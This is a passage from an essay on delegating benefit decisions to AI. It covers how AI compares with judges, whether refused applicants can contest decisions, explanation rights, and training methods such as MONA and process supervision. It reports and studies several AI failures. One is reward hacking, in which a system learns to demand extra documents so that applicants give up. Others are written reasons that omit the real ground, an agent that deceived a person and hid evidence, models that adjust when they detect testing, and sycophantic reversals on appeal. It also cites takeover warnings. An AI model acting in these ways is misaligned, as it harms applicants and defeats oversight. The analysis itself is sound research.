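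A larger experiment with other judges didn't find the same thing. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. The judges had to work out which state's law governed the claim, which could affect whether damages were limited. Some had to apply a rule, which leaves little room for argument, and others a standard, which calls for more judgment. The experiment also varied how sympathetic the parties were. Sympathy had no detectable effect, but the evidence that the law had an effect was also weak at best.

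Posner and Saran then gave the same case to GPT-5. *Silicon Formalism*, their paper on the experiment, reports that GPT-5 complied with the law 100% of the time and the judges 52%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, under the rule or the standard. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, also says that the models applied the law without mistakes and that the judges were inconsistent.

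The 52% figure fits a dislike of compensation caps about as well as it fits guessing by the judges. In an earlier version of their paper (2021), Klerman and Spamann noted with surprise that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. If the cap applied in half the versions of the case, a judge who always awarded full compensation would comply with the law half the time. Judges who guessed would make errors in both directions, while judges who disliked caps would mostly award too much.

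### Error or judgment

*Silicon Formalism* counts any departure from the law as an error, as the original experiment did, but concedes that some departures may be legitimate. Departures are most plausibly legitimate where the judges had to apply a standard, because a standard is meant to leave them discretion. Posner and Saran also defended judges' flexibility in their first paper. The US bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes them as arguing that the judges' apparent weakness is really a strength, because people can depart from rules that would lead to bad results.

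They also argue that GPT-4o probably did worse than the judges because it decided like a student, and nobody thinks students are better judges than professionals. In 2026, Posner similarly asked his audience whether they would want law students to be judges. This argument isn't very convincing, because it assumes that the professionals decided the case the right way, which the experiment was meant to examine. Experienced judges may be better than students at finding facts or managing a trial but worse at setting aside sympathy for a defendant.

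There are better ways to tell judgment from error. A judge who deliberately departed from the cap should be able to say so and give a reason that an appeal court would at least consider, and she should reach the same result if she sees the case again a month later. If she misread which state the accident happened in, or never noticed the cap, she made a mistake, however fair the result. According to Posner's lecture, the judges sometimes made factual and legal errors, so the 61 decisions probably include both deliberate departures and mistakes. Mistakes may also have been more likely in the experiment than in court, because federal judges normally have clerks to research technical questions like this one.

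The defence of flexibility is weaker for most officials than for judges. Courts develop the law, and a judge who thinks a precedent is unjust can sometimes distinguish it or help change it. A benefits officer has only the discretion that the statute gives her. If the hardship statute capped grants at £1,000, an officer who paid £1,500 out of kindness would be acting unlawfully, and a system that never did so would be better at this part of the job. But she would still have discretion within the cap, and deciding strictly by formula might fetter it. The experiments show that current language models are very good at following the law where it settles the case, as it did in the accident case, at least as the researchers scored it. But the law leaves open many choices between deserving applicants.

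*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) tried to get around the lack of a right answer in criminal sentencing by using the judges' average sentence as the benchmark. It found that every model tested came closer to that average than the judges did, and concluded that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately.

A model that comes closer than most judges to their average sentence has been shown to be moderate, but not more accurate. Suppose three judges would give the same burglar two, four and nine years. The average is five, so the judges miss it by three years, one year and four years. A model that gives six years misses by one, which beats two of the judges and ties with the third. It is a moderate sentencer, much as Goldberg's composite psychologist was a moderate diagnostician. If judges as a whole have been too harsh on burglars for decades, the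 model is too harsh as well. It still helps a defendant whose judge would have given nine years.

Language models can also disagree with each other as much as magistrates do. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, asked different models whether a client should break a contract and pay damages when that was more profitable. On identical cases, one model recommended breaking the contract 3.9% of the time and another recommended it every time. Telling the models to act as an attorney moved some towards breach and others away from it. The models were advising a client rather than making a ruling, so they might agree more if asked to apply a statute. But where the law permits either answer, an agency that chooses a model may also be choosing a policy without knowing it. It could find out fairly cheaply by running a few hundred old hardship files through several models before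 buying one.

Posner said in his lecture that for a close call he would want "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". An agency that used one language model for all its decisions would settle similar close calls in much the same way, so it would treat applicants more equally than two officers with different habits would. But the model's training might then determine how those close calls were decided.

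## Whether the person affected can contest the decision

However an agency decides close cases, some of the people it refuses will think it decided theirs wrongly. *Contestability* is an affected person's practical ability to learn the grounds for a decision, dispute them and get the decision changed. The woman who stopped looking for work to nurse her father has to complete all four of these steps: find out that the agency has refused her, find out why, show that one of its grounds is false, forbidden or incomplete, and get her case to someone with the power to change the result.

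Reformers have concentrated on explaining decisions to the people affected. Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that this isn't enough. If a lender tells an applicant that her credit history is too short, she understands the decision, but she can't check the data, compare herself with similar applicants or test whether a different answer would have changed the result.

Stewart collected 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions from 19 countries and recorded how much evidence about the system the challengers obtained. Among the finished cases, challengers with at least some evidence won 101 of 109, and challengers with none won 1 of 11.

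The gap is very large, but it probably exaggerates how much evidence helps. Stewart says it almost certainly reflects which cases reach court. He also coded all the cases alone. In borderline cases, he counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is easier for people who already have a good case. Evidence also didn't help where the law offered no remedy. In all six cases against online platforms, the challengers got full access but lost because an American statute shields platforms from liability.

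### Finding out about the refusal

Conticelli, in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, discusses a hypothetical case based on a real Dutch one. A restaurant owner applies through a government platform for a pandemic bonus. The platform displays a message saying she is ineligible and won't let her correct or resubmit the form. When she contacts the office, she learns that the message was the formal refusal. Nobody heard her side, and the message gave no reasons, so she can't tell whether she failed a condition or mistyped a number.

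Conticelli compares how lawyers from several countries would treat the case. Many assumed that the message could itself be a decision, and she thinks a refusal without reasons or a hearing would probably be open to review. Their assumption is a more sensible starting point than the majority's approach in *Pintarich*, which could leave the restaurant owner with no decision to challenge.

Whatever system it uses, an agency can fix this part of the problem cheaply by sending a dated letter that identifies the decision, discloses that software made it and gives the deadline for a challenge. The letter helps less if an optimizing system also controls when to reply and which documents to request. Such a system can leave an application pending until the applicant gives up, so the agency never issues a refusal that a letter could report. The agency would then need a time limit after which silence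 counts as a refusal.

### The duty to give reasons

Sales explains that English law places no general duty on public bodies to give reasons. Many statutes impose one, and courts will usually imply one where a decision resembles a court's or where fairness requires it. In *Doody* (1993), the Home Secretary had set minimum terms for prisoners serving life for murder without explaining how he chose them. The House of Lords held that he had to give reasons that showed "how his mind is working". Being refused a hardship grant is less serious than spending years in prison, but a family facing eviction could reasonably argue that fairness requires reasons for the refusal too.

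American law puts more weight on reasons once a case reaches court. In *SEC v Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had stopped a company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought during its reorganisation. The commission relied on earlier court rulings, but the Supreme Court thought those rulings did not support the order. The government's lawyers also defended the order on other grounds, which the Court refused to consider because a court must judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency relied on.

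The commission reconsidered, reached the same result with a fuller explanation, and won when the case returned to the Court in 1947. An applicant who successfully challenges an agency's reasons may therefore get only a second refusal with better reasons. The challenge is still useful because the agency has to reconsider and may change its mind.

English courts are also suspicious of late reasons, because even an honest official may reshape an explanation to answer the challenge. Sales says that an official who had to give reasons at the time of the decision can't ordinarily change or expand them afterwards, particularly if no record from the time supports the new version. Where the official gave no reasons at the time, courts have sometimes accepted an explanation in later letters. Sales thinks they may be more willing to do this for automated systems, because producing reasons immediately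 could slow those systems down. He would still want judges to examine late reasons closely if the responsible official can't personally explain the result.

That concession now seems too generous, because a language model can write reasons in seconds, and an agency using a statistical model can store the inputs, score and model version with each decision at almost no cost. If the agency doesn't keep these records and runs an updated model on the file a year later, the result is evidence about the updated model, not about why the woman lost.

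The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg's work suggests that the law demands reasons from human deciders precisely because they are inscrutable. That is a good answer to people who defend algorithms, who often say that officials are black boxes too. Nobody can observe an officer's reasoning directly, so the law makes her write down reasons. Writing them may force her to notice a gap in her thinking, and other people can then check them against the file. On this view, an inscrutable model's decisions need written reasons at least as much as an officer's do. But if other people can test the model directly, those tests might serve some of the purposes that written reasons serve for officers.

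### An honest refusal letter

Suppose the agency must explain its refusal to the woman truthfully. What it can tell her depends heavily on how it built the system.

| System | Honest reason for the refusal | What she could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the official | Officers usually refused files with similar details | Her details, or the lawfulness of the old decisions |
| System that maximizes employment after a year | A grant would do more for other applicants' chances of work | Her details, the forecast, or the choice of target |
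| Language model given the statute and her file | The reasons it wrote, if those determined the result | Any reason in the letter |

The agency's honest reason for a refusal is weakest when its model imitates officials, because the statute doesn't recognise "officers refused people like you" as a ground. The agency will be tempted to tell the claimant instead that she made "insufficient efforts to find work". That may correctly identify the input that lowered her score, but nobody judged her efforts insufficient. The model also had no field for her father's illness, so a letter from his hospital can't change the score. She needs an officer to look at her case from scratch.

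The optimizing system has a clearer reason for its decision, though the agency may find it embarrassing. The applicant can't easily refute the forecast. Even finding a job next month wouldn't disprove an estimate that the grant would have raised her chances by two percentage points. But she can challenge what the system optimizes for without knowing anything about the software, by arguing that the statute requires the officer to consider her children and the system looks only at employment. If this purely legal argument succeeds, the agency has to change the system for everyone.

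The language model's letter seems the most useful. It might explain that she stopped looking for work in March but her evidence of her father's illness begins in May. She could then send an earlier hospital letter. Lawyers and welfare advisers already know how to argue this kind of case, which is an advantage of procedural fidelity, provided that the reasons in the letter are the ones that determined the decision.

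When an agency can't explain each result, Abiri suggests that it instead publish stable principles for what the model is meant to do and not do, send short plain-language reasons when the consequences are serious, and guarantee a second look. These measures would help people accept the system as legitimate. The woman couldn't learn from a published principle which line of her form was wrong, though, so she would have to rely mostly on the second look to contest the decision.

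### The European right to an explanation

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. It also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union has interpreted these provisions in two cases about credit scores.

In *SCHUFA* (2023), a German credit agency argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. For delegated AI, this stops a public agency from avoiding the rules on automated decisions simply by having an officer approve whatever the system recommends. The ruling leaves open how strongly an officer has to rely on the score for those rules to apply.

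The other case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts how her request for an explanation reached the EU's top court. In February 2025, the court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. Handing over the algorithm or describing every computational step wouldn't meet this requirement.

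The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. For the hardship grant, the agency could tell the woman that five job applications in the last month would have changed the outcome, so she would know what to contest. If a company claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then balances the two sides' rights.

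Researchers in 2026 have been less enthusiastic about how this works in practice. SmarterArticles describes a review that found that academic work meant to connect explainable AI with the law mostly fails to do so. It also describes a Polish legal scholar's argument that technical explanations are a "regulatory fiction", and work by three researchers in Germany showing that the most popular explanation methods can't establish whether a decision was wrong.

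A common way to explain an applicant's score is to start with the average score and divide the difference among the inputs. Suppose the average is 60 and a woman who is nursing her father scores 40, because her low income adds 10, her children add 5 and her lack of job applications subtracts 35. The arithmetic is exact, and it correctly shows that job search is the problem. But she has to look to the statute to find out whether 35 points is a reasonable deduction, or whether someone in her position should lose any points.

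Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, base rights to an explanation of AI used in courts on the values of contestation. Those values are also a good basis for judging explanations of benefits decisions. A precise list of how much each of 60 factors contributed to a decision might be worse for a claimant than a short explanation that identifies a mistake she can prove.

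The EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems. Since the Act's main duties for those systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, the GDPR is the more dependable basis for a claim today.

### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

A fluent letter explaining a decision can leave out the fact that determined it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested how often AI models' written reasoning has this flaw. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

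Both models are old, and current ones may have different rates. But the experiment's design fits the legal problem well. If the hint were instead a clue to the applicant's nationality, a model could decide the case on that forbidden ground while writing a careful letter about job search, and a court that read only the letter would find nothing wrong with it.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested what sways models that decide legal disputes. They took 15 appeals from the US, Ireland, and England and Wales on which the judges had disagreed, and had four AI models act as advocates, writing arguments for each side. They then had models in 20 configurations decide the cases. They assigned advocates to sides at random, so each advocate would have won half the time if the quality of the arguments made no difference. The stronger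 advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on which model was judging. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

A good judge should be open to persuasion, so some of this effect is desirable. Advocates won slightly more often when the researchers gave them the arguments lawyers had used in the real case, which suggests that legal content mattered somewhat. But GPT-4o was consistently the least persuasive advocate to the models, while neither of the two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 comparisons, so their judgments weren't a very reliable standard. No human judges decided the cases, so the experiment can't show that models are easier to sway than people.

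The order of the arguments is harder to defend as a reason for a decision, and no refusal letter would list it among the grounds. Suttle and Lillis reran some of the cases with the two sides in reverse order, and the winner changed in between 11% and 58% of trials, depending on the model. Some of this is random variation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which changed least, gave its usual answer only 92% of the time when it decided the same case repeatedly without arguments, and at that rate two runs could disagree up to 15% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same calculation gives at most 6%, but reversing the order changed 18% of its results.

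These cases were unusually hard, and decisions on a routine hardship claim should be more stable. Suttle and Lillis also noticed that a model occasionally named a winner that seemed to contradict its own reasoning. Software might catch such mismatches. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a tool that checks whether the explanation for a decision is legally admissible. The tool doesn't assess whether the decision is right, and an admissible explanation could still be unrelated to how the model reached its answer.

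The best available way to check whether refusal letters omit a reason is to change the file and see whether the decision changes. An agency could run the woman's application 100 times as it stands and 100 times without her transfers to a bank abroad. If awards rose from 48 to 70, a difference too large to put down to chance, while every refusal letter discussed only her job search, the letters would be leaving out the effect of the transfers.

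Stewart wants to give affected people the right to run a version of this test. They could submit altered inputs and see whether the result changed, without seeing inside the model. An obvious objection is that applicants would search for the answers that win approval and then enter them. Routing access through licensed representatives in high-risk areas, as Stewart proposes, would help, and the agency could still ask for documents before paying anyone.

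The test would work best on a model of the official, where one altered form gives a definite answer. A language model's result can vary by chance, so the applicant would need to run it many times. An optimizing system with money for 500 grants ranks applicants against each other, so she would also need to know that week's cut-off.

Explanations that people can't test may do harm. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports research from University College Dublin in which explaining how the AI worked increased people's trust in unfavourable rulings and made them less likely to want to appeal. This saves everyone trouble if the explanation is accurate, but a fluent, wrong explanation will discourage people with good cases from appealing. An agency therefore shouldn't treat a fall in appeals as evidence that its decisions have improved.

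### Whether a person has to do the reasoning

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale (2025) argues in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* that in many cases a person must work out the reasons for a decision in response to the applicant's arguments, even if a machine could write accurate reasons. He makes an exception for simple, low-stakes decisions, such as ticketing a driver filmed running a red light, as long as people can appeal to a person reasonably soon.

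His main example is Nevada's plan to use a Google AI service in unemployment appeals. The system reads the hearing transcript and the evidence and drafts a ruling, which a human referee reviews and signs. Officials hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee can't read much of a disputed file in five minutes. If the draft misreports what a witness said and the referee misses it, the claimant may be stuck with the mistake, because a Nevada court can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's.

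Pasquale finds legal support in the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman* (1995). A statute required a minister to consider representations about a site that Aboriginal women regarded as sacred, but he relied on a summary of some of them. The Federal Court held that this was not enough. Justice Burchett said that the minister had to "apply his own mind to the issues", and Justice Kiefel added that a minister who reads only a summary is considering somebody else's view of the representations. *Peko-Wallsend* allows more reliance on departmental summaries, so the extent of this duty depends on what the statute requires an official to consider. Pasquale accepts that a minister needn't read every page of a 700-page submission, only the core arguments that might decide the case.

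Part of his argument is that generative AI merely predicts the next word, without the experience that lets a person appreciate what a refusal will do to someone. Sales similarly thinks hearings are valuable partly because the applicant feels that a fellow human being has listened. These are serious reasons to keep people involved in decisions about homes and livelihoods, but they don't establish that human involvement makes a decision easier to contest. The woman nursing her father may be better able to answer an accurate machine-written letter than a sympathetic officer's two-line refusal.

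Pasquale's argument also depends on being able to tell whether the referee thought about the case. He discusses law professor Adam Samaha's idea of auditing officials for thoughtfulness, and Samaha's doubts about whether anyone could define or verify it. Nevada could at least record how long referees spend on each draft and how often they change it. If referees sign 99% of drafts within two minutes, a court should doubt that they thought about the cases themselves.

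In *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning*, an essay for the legal blog Balkinization, Cofone argues that courts and agencies that use AI must still defend the reasoning behind their decisions, though AI sometimes makes this harder. Unlike Pasquale's position, this one doesn't obviously rule out machine-written reasons. An agency could use them if it could defend them when someone objected.

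Cofone's example is the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal. During much of the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning system to flag possibly fraudulent claims for a benefit that helps parents pay for daycare. The system gave some families higher risk scores because of characteristics such as dual nationality. Civil servants reviewed the flagged claims, but the authority did not tell them why the system had flagged each one. The authority wrongly accused more than 26,000 families.

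Human review gave the families very little protection. The reviewers knew only that the algorithm had flagged a family as suspicious. They weren't told why, so they couldn't notice that the suspicion rested on a second passport, and the flag gave them a reason to read every missing receipt as confirmation. The families were in an even worse position, since they had to disprove an accusation whose basis even the reviewers didn't know.

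The algorithm caused only part of the damage. The authority also applied a rule under which parents who couldn't document part of their childcare costs could lose the whole year's benefit and owe tens of thousands of euros. Parents could appeal, but the highest administrative court upheld the rule until 2019. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. A perfect explanation of the risk scores would have helped families expose the discrimination, but it wouldn't have helped parents who were missing a receipt while the courts accepted the rule.

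### Challenging the system as a whole

Individual applicants struggle to get evidence about software. As Sales explains, English judicial review normally works from written evidence, with no automatic disclosure of documents, no cross-examination and few experts. Judges rely on the public body's *duty of candour*, which requires it to explain the relevant facts fully. This works reasonably well when the dispute is about what a minister knew, but badly when the official responsible doesn't know why the model produced a score. Sales expects that courts will need more expert evidence, sometimes cross-examination, and confidentiality arrangements for commercial code. He warns that this will be slow and expensive. Someone who needs a hardship grant to pay her rent won't be able to afford a statistician to help her contest the decision.

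Her own file may not contain evidence of bias anyway. Suppose the system refuses 30% of citizens and 36% of foreign nationals with similar incomes, families and job searches. A charity that collects 50 cases from each group would have only weak evidence, because a gap that large would appear by chance about half the time even if the system treated both groups alike. With 2,000 cases from each group, it would do so less than once in 10,000 times. Sales likewise says that bias in an opaque system may go undetected until the system has made enough decisions for a pattern to emerge.

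Supporters of outcome optimization have a good reply to the complaint that their systems are hard to challenge. A stated target and a record of every decision may not help one applicant much, but they can help a group a great deal. Researchers found the fault in the American healthcare algorithm by comparing its target, future cost, with patients' health. A campaigner would struggle to identify a common policy to challenge in an office of 200 officers who each weigh the factors privately.

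Challenges of this kind have worked. Stewart describes the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's case against iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose hiring software filtered out older applicants. The commission could show this from the pattern of results across applicants, and the company settled for $365,000 in 2023. In Britain, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, brought a legal challenge against a Home Office tool that gave visa applications risk ratings, and the Home Office agreed in 2020 to stop using it.

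These examples support auditability more than optimization. The iTutorGroup case didn't depend on the software predicting an outcome, and an agency could keep the same records for a model of the official or a language model. The distinctive advantage of an optimizing system is its written target, which campaigners can compare with the statute before anyone is refused. They can do this only if the agency publishes the target and keeps the data in a form that outsiders can use. An agency worried about lawsuits has an incentive to do neither, so a legislature would probably have to require both.

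A successful group challenge also may not help the woman nursing her father. If a court orders the agency to treat citizens and foreign nationals equally, the corrected system may still reject her application because it has no field for caring for a sick parent. Statistics about large groups are bad at revealing unusual circumstances like hers, so she needs someone to read her letter.

### Someone with the power to change the result

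Australia's aged-care system fails at this last step because assessors can't change a funding level they think is wrong. Explaining the algorithm better wouldn't fix that. The planned process for exceptional circumstances would help only if the people running it can override the score for ordinary clinical reasons.

Suttle and Lillis's results suggest caution about having an agency's language model reconsider its own refusals, even though this would be quick and almost free. They asked models to decide a case without arguments, then gave them an argument for the other side. The models saw this argument either as part of a fresh case or alongside their own earlier decision.

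| Model | Changed its answer, fresh case | Changed its answer after seeing its earlier decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (larger thinking budget) | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-5.1 (low reasoning effort) | 19% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (larger thinking budget) | 7% | 10% |

Claude often gave way when someone argued against its earlier decision, which Suttle and Lillis attribute to training that makes models too agreeable. GPT-5.1 tended to stick to its decisions. Neither tendency is suitable for deciding appeals. With a model like Claude, applicants who kept arguing would do better than those who didn't know to complain. With one like GPT-5.1, an appeal might rarely change the outcome. A better design would give the file and the applicant's new evidence to an officer, or at least to a different model that hasn't seen the refusal.

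Officers' time will be a constraint. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. An applicant can now produce a ten-page appeal with almost no effort. This helps people who could never have written one, and some of their appeals will identify real mistakes. But if appeals triple and the number of officers stays the same, each appeal will get a third of the attention, and the agency will be under pressure to automate appeals as well.

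The agency could use some of the money it saves on first decisions to pay for reconsideration, and set the amount before it buys the system. If automation saves £20 on each of 100,000 applications, the £2 million saved would pay for 80,000 half-hour reviews at £25 each in officer time, far more than people are likely to request. Abiri adds that remedies should correct the rule as well as the individual result. If the officer accepts that nursing a dying parent excuses a gap in job search, the agency should ask about this on the form and look for earlier applicants it refused for the same reason, most of whom will never have appealed.

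## Which training method keeps a capable system within its mandate

Appeals correct mistakes after a decision is made, but an agency can prevent some of those mistakes through the way it trains the system. The choice of training method matters most when the system runs a whole case instead of giving a single verdict. Such a system might spend several weeks requesting documents, writing to an employer and summarising the evidence before deciding. Each step affects the next, so the system can drift outside its mandate even if every step looks ordinary.

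### What each objective teaches

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system gets a reward after each step, and training searches for the behaviour with the highest average total:

> total = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ the reward for the second, and so on. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The first step gets credit for all the rewards that follow it, which is how a system learns to plan. The system can also learn to take early steps that lead to a high score nobody wanted it to get.

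An agency can meet the target "no repeat application within a year" by discouraging people from reapplying. Suppose the system can ask the woman nursing her father for one hospital letter or for five documents, and closes her file as incomplete if she doesn't send everything. Asking for one document carries a penalty of 0.01 for staff time, and 60% of such applicants don't reapply. Asking for five carries a penalty of 0.05, and 80% don't reapply, because more of them give up. If meeting the target earns a reward of 1 at the next step and the discount factor γ is 0.95, asking for one document is worth −0.01 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.56. Asking for five is worth −0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.71, so the system learns to ask for five.

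Imitation by behavioural cloning makes the officer's recorded action more likely at each step, regardless of later results. If officers asked for one letter in 90% of such files, the system will usually ask for one, no matter how well asking for five would have scored. It may copy officers who discouraged people, but training doesn't push it to find new ways of discouraging them.

### Why strong optimization finds the flaws in a score

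Suppose one in every 1,000 ways of handling cases exploits a flaw in the score to outscore every honest way. A system that tries ten ways at random has about a 1% chance of finding one. With 1,000 tries the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is nearly 100%. Training then makes the strategy more common, because the score is its only measure of what the agency wants, and the agency sees only that the score is rising. A more capable system searches better, so the same flawed score becomes more dangerous as systems improve.

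OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described reward hacking, in which a badly specified reward can lead a system to collect reward signals at the expense of other measures of success. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hacks that take one step from hacks that take several. A chatbot that flatters a user to get a good rating is using a one-step hack. If a system demands unnecessary documents and then closes the file, the hack takes two steps, and an officer who reviewed either step alone might see nothing wrong.

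People may also be unable to tell a hack from a discovery. When the Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, one of its moves looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Go is scored only by who wins, so a strange move that wins is a good move. If a hardship system found a strange strategy that cut repeat applications, the strategy might be a new form of excellent casework or a new way of wearing applicants down.

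Current systems can deceive people as well as flatter them. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports on a UK AI Security Institute evaluation of an agent built on Anthropic's Claude. When a person stood in the way of its assigned task, the agent deceived that person and hid evidence of what it had done.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, used this example in lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *Driverless* (Wells 2026) reports that he meant a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and nobody can stop them. According to Field, he and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton argued in part that training rewards a system for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that systems are learning to game the grading.

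Christiano's forecast concerns systems far more powerful than a hardship scheme needs, but an agency can take his point about scores seriously without accepting his dates. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) also reports him saying that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they believe the evaluator wants. A vendor's test on a few hundred old files is therefore weaker evidence than a check on a random sample of live cases.

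Agencies could keep repairing the score whenever they find a flaw. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects such repairs and better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Repairs also depend on somebody noticing the problem, and in the hardship scheme the first to notice would be applicants who have given up.

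### Rewarding the steps

*Process supervision* rewards the steps of a system's reasoning, while outcome supervision rewards only the end result. With process supervision, an officer might score each of the system's requests for documents and each paragraph of its draft reasons, instead of waiting a year to see who reapplied.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), an early OpenAI study, compared feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers. A language model wrote solutions to difficult maths problems, and people marked each step as correct, wrong or ambiguous, producing about 800,000 labels. The researchers trained one scoring model on these labels and another on whether the final answers were right, then used each to select the best of many solutions to new problems. The model trained on steps selected a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test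 problems. On recent science and maths exam questions, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on final answers.

The step-trained scorer estimated the chance that each step was correct and multiplied the estimates together. A ten-step solution with a 95% chance at every step got a score of about 60%, and one very doubtful step could result in a low score even if the final answer was right. An agency might want its system scored the same way, so that an unlawful reason lowers the score even if the resulting refusal is lawful.

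Lightman and colleagues wrote that process supervision had a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. The maths scores are now dated, and even then the researchers said they didn't know whether the result would hold outside maths. People can check a step in a maths solution with near certainty, but they can't check in the same way whether an officer gave a third child enough weight. The researchers also didn't use reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions. The scorer only chose among finished solutions, so the experiment couldn't show what a system would learn if it were trained to produce whatever the scorer rated highly.

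Developers who do use reinforcement learning can add step scores to the final reward. If officers give the request for one document +0.05 and the request for five −0.05, the totals become 0.61 and 0.66, and the system still learns to ask for five. Scores of +0.1 and −0.1 would reverse the order, but the agency doesn't know in advance how big the penalty has to be. The system may also find another request that officers would approve and that discourages just as many people.

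Step scores can also make a system worse at reaching the final result. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, prove that optimizing step rewards reliably preserves the best final outcome only if, in every situation, any action that is best by total step reward is also best by the final outcome. The two kinds of reward can differ in size as long as this condition holds.

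Their main experiment used a task in which a system has to identify a hidden answer. The system can consult tools that give imperfect evidence, with a penalty for each use, and it can answer at any time. Systems trained on the final result behaved most like the mathematically optimal planner, while those trained on the immediate progress of each step behaved most like a rule that looks only one step ahead. The researchers then varied how much credit an action got for later progress, from none to all. The trained systems switched from resembling the one-step rule more closely to resembling the optimal planner more closely when the credit was between 50% and 70%. The last conflicts between the two rewards disappeared between 90% and 95%. A small pretrained language model showed the same contrast between outcome and one-step rewards when it worked from written descriptions of the tools. All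 these tasks were small and well defined, with reward rules that the researchers wrote by hand.

In the hardship scheme, a hospital letter might prove that the woman's father is ill, and a neighbour's statement might prove that she is the one nursing him. If neither document changes the decision without the other, a score for immediate progress penalises the first request and gives it no credit. The system would then learn to decide without asking for either, although a good officer would ask for both.

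Developers can avoid this by designing step rewards that leave the ranking of final outcomes unchanged. But doing so is only worthwhile if the agency's target ranks those outcomes correctly. If the target rewards discouraging people, these step rewards preserve that incentive.

The same difficulty affects a newer method. *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) points out that step-level signals can compete with the final result when developers train on both. Its method uses step-level signals only to divide the credit that the final result has earned. If an attempt with four steps succeeds, for example, the steps might get 1.3, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.7 units of credit instead of one each. Across three benchmarks and three language models, this improved performance by an average of 10.6% over a standard method that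 gives every step the same credit.

This method is a sensible way to train a system to shop online or answer questions, which were two of the benchmarks. It suits a legal mandate less well because the weights are always positive, so even the worst-rated step earns some credit in a case that meets the target. An officer's objection that a step was unlawful should be able to outweigh a good result, but the method's design prevents this.

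### Approval without the result

Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, stop later rewards from influencing earlier steps at all. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training is short-sighted because it considers only the reward for the current step, but an overseer looks ahead on the system's behalf by judging how useful that step will be for the rest of the task. The long sum of discounted rewards shrinks to two terms:

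> reward for a step = rᴵ + rᴬ

The first term is the immediate reward and the second is the overseer's approval. For the hardship grant, training might work like this:

1. The system reads the file and proposes a step, such as asking for the hospital letter.
2. An officer, or a model trained on officers' ratings, judges how much this step should help to decide the application properly. The rating doesn't depend on what actually happened afterwards.
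3. Training makes the step more or less likely according to the immediate reward plus the rating.
4. The case continues, and training treats the next step as a separate problem.

Suppose the officer rates the request for one letter at 0.6 and the request for five documents at 0.2. Subtracting staff time lowers these scores to 0.59 and 0.15, so the system learns to ask for the letter. The calculation leaves out the 80% of applicants who would not have reapplied.

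This works only if the agency asks the officer the right question. If it asked her to predict which request would lead to fewer repeat applications, an honest and perceptive officer would rate the request for five documents higher, and her approval would reintroduce the bad target.

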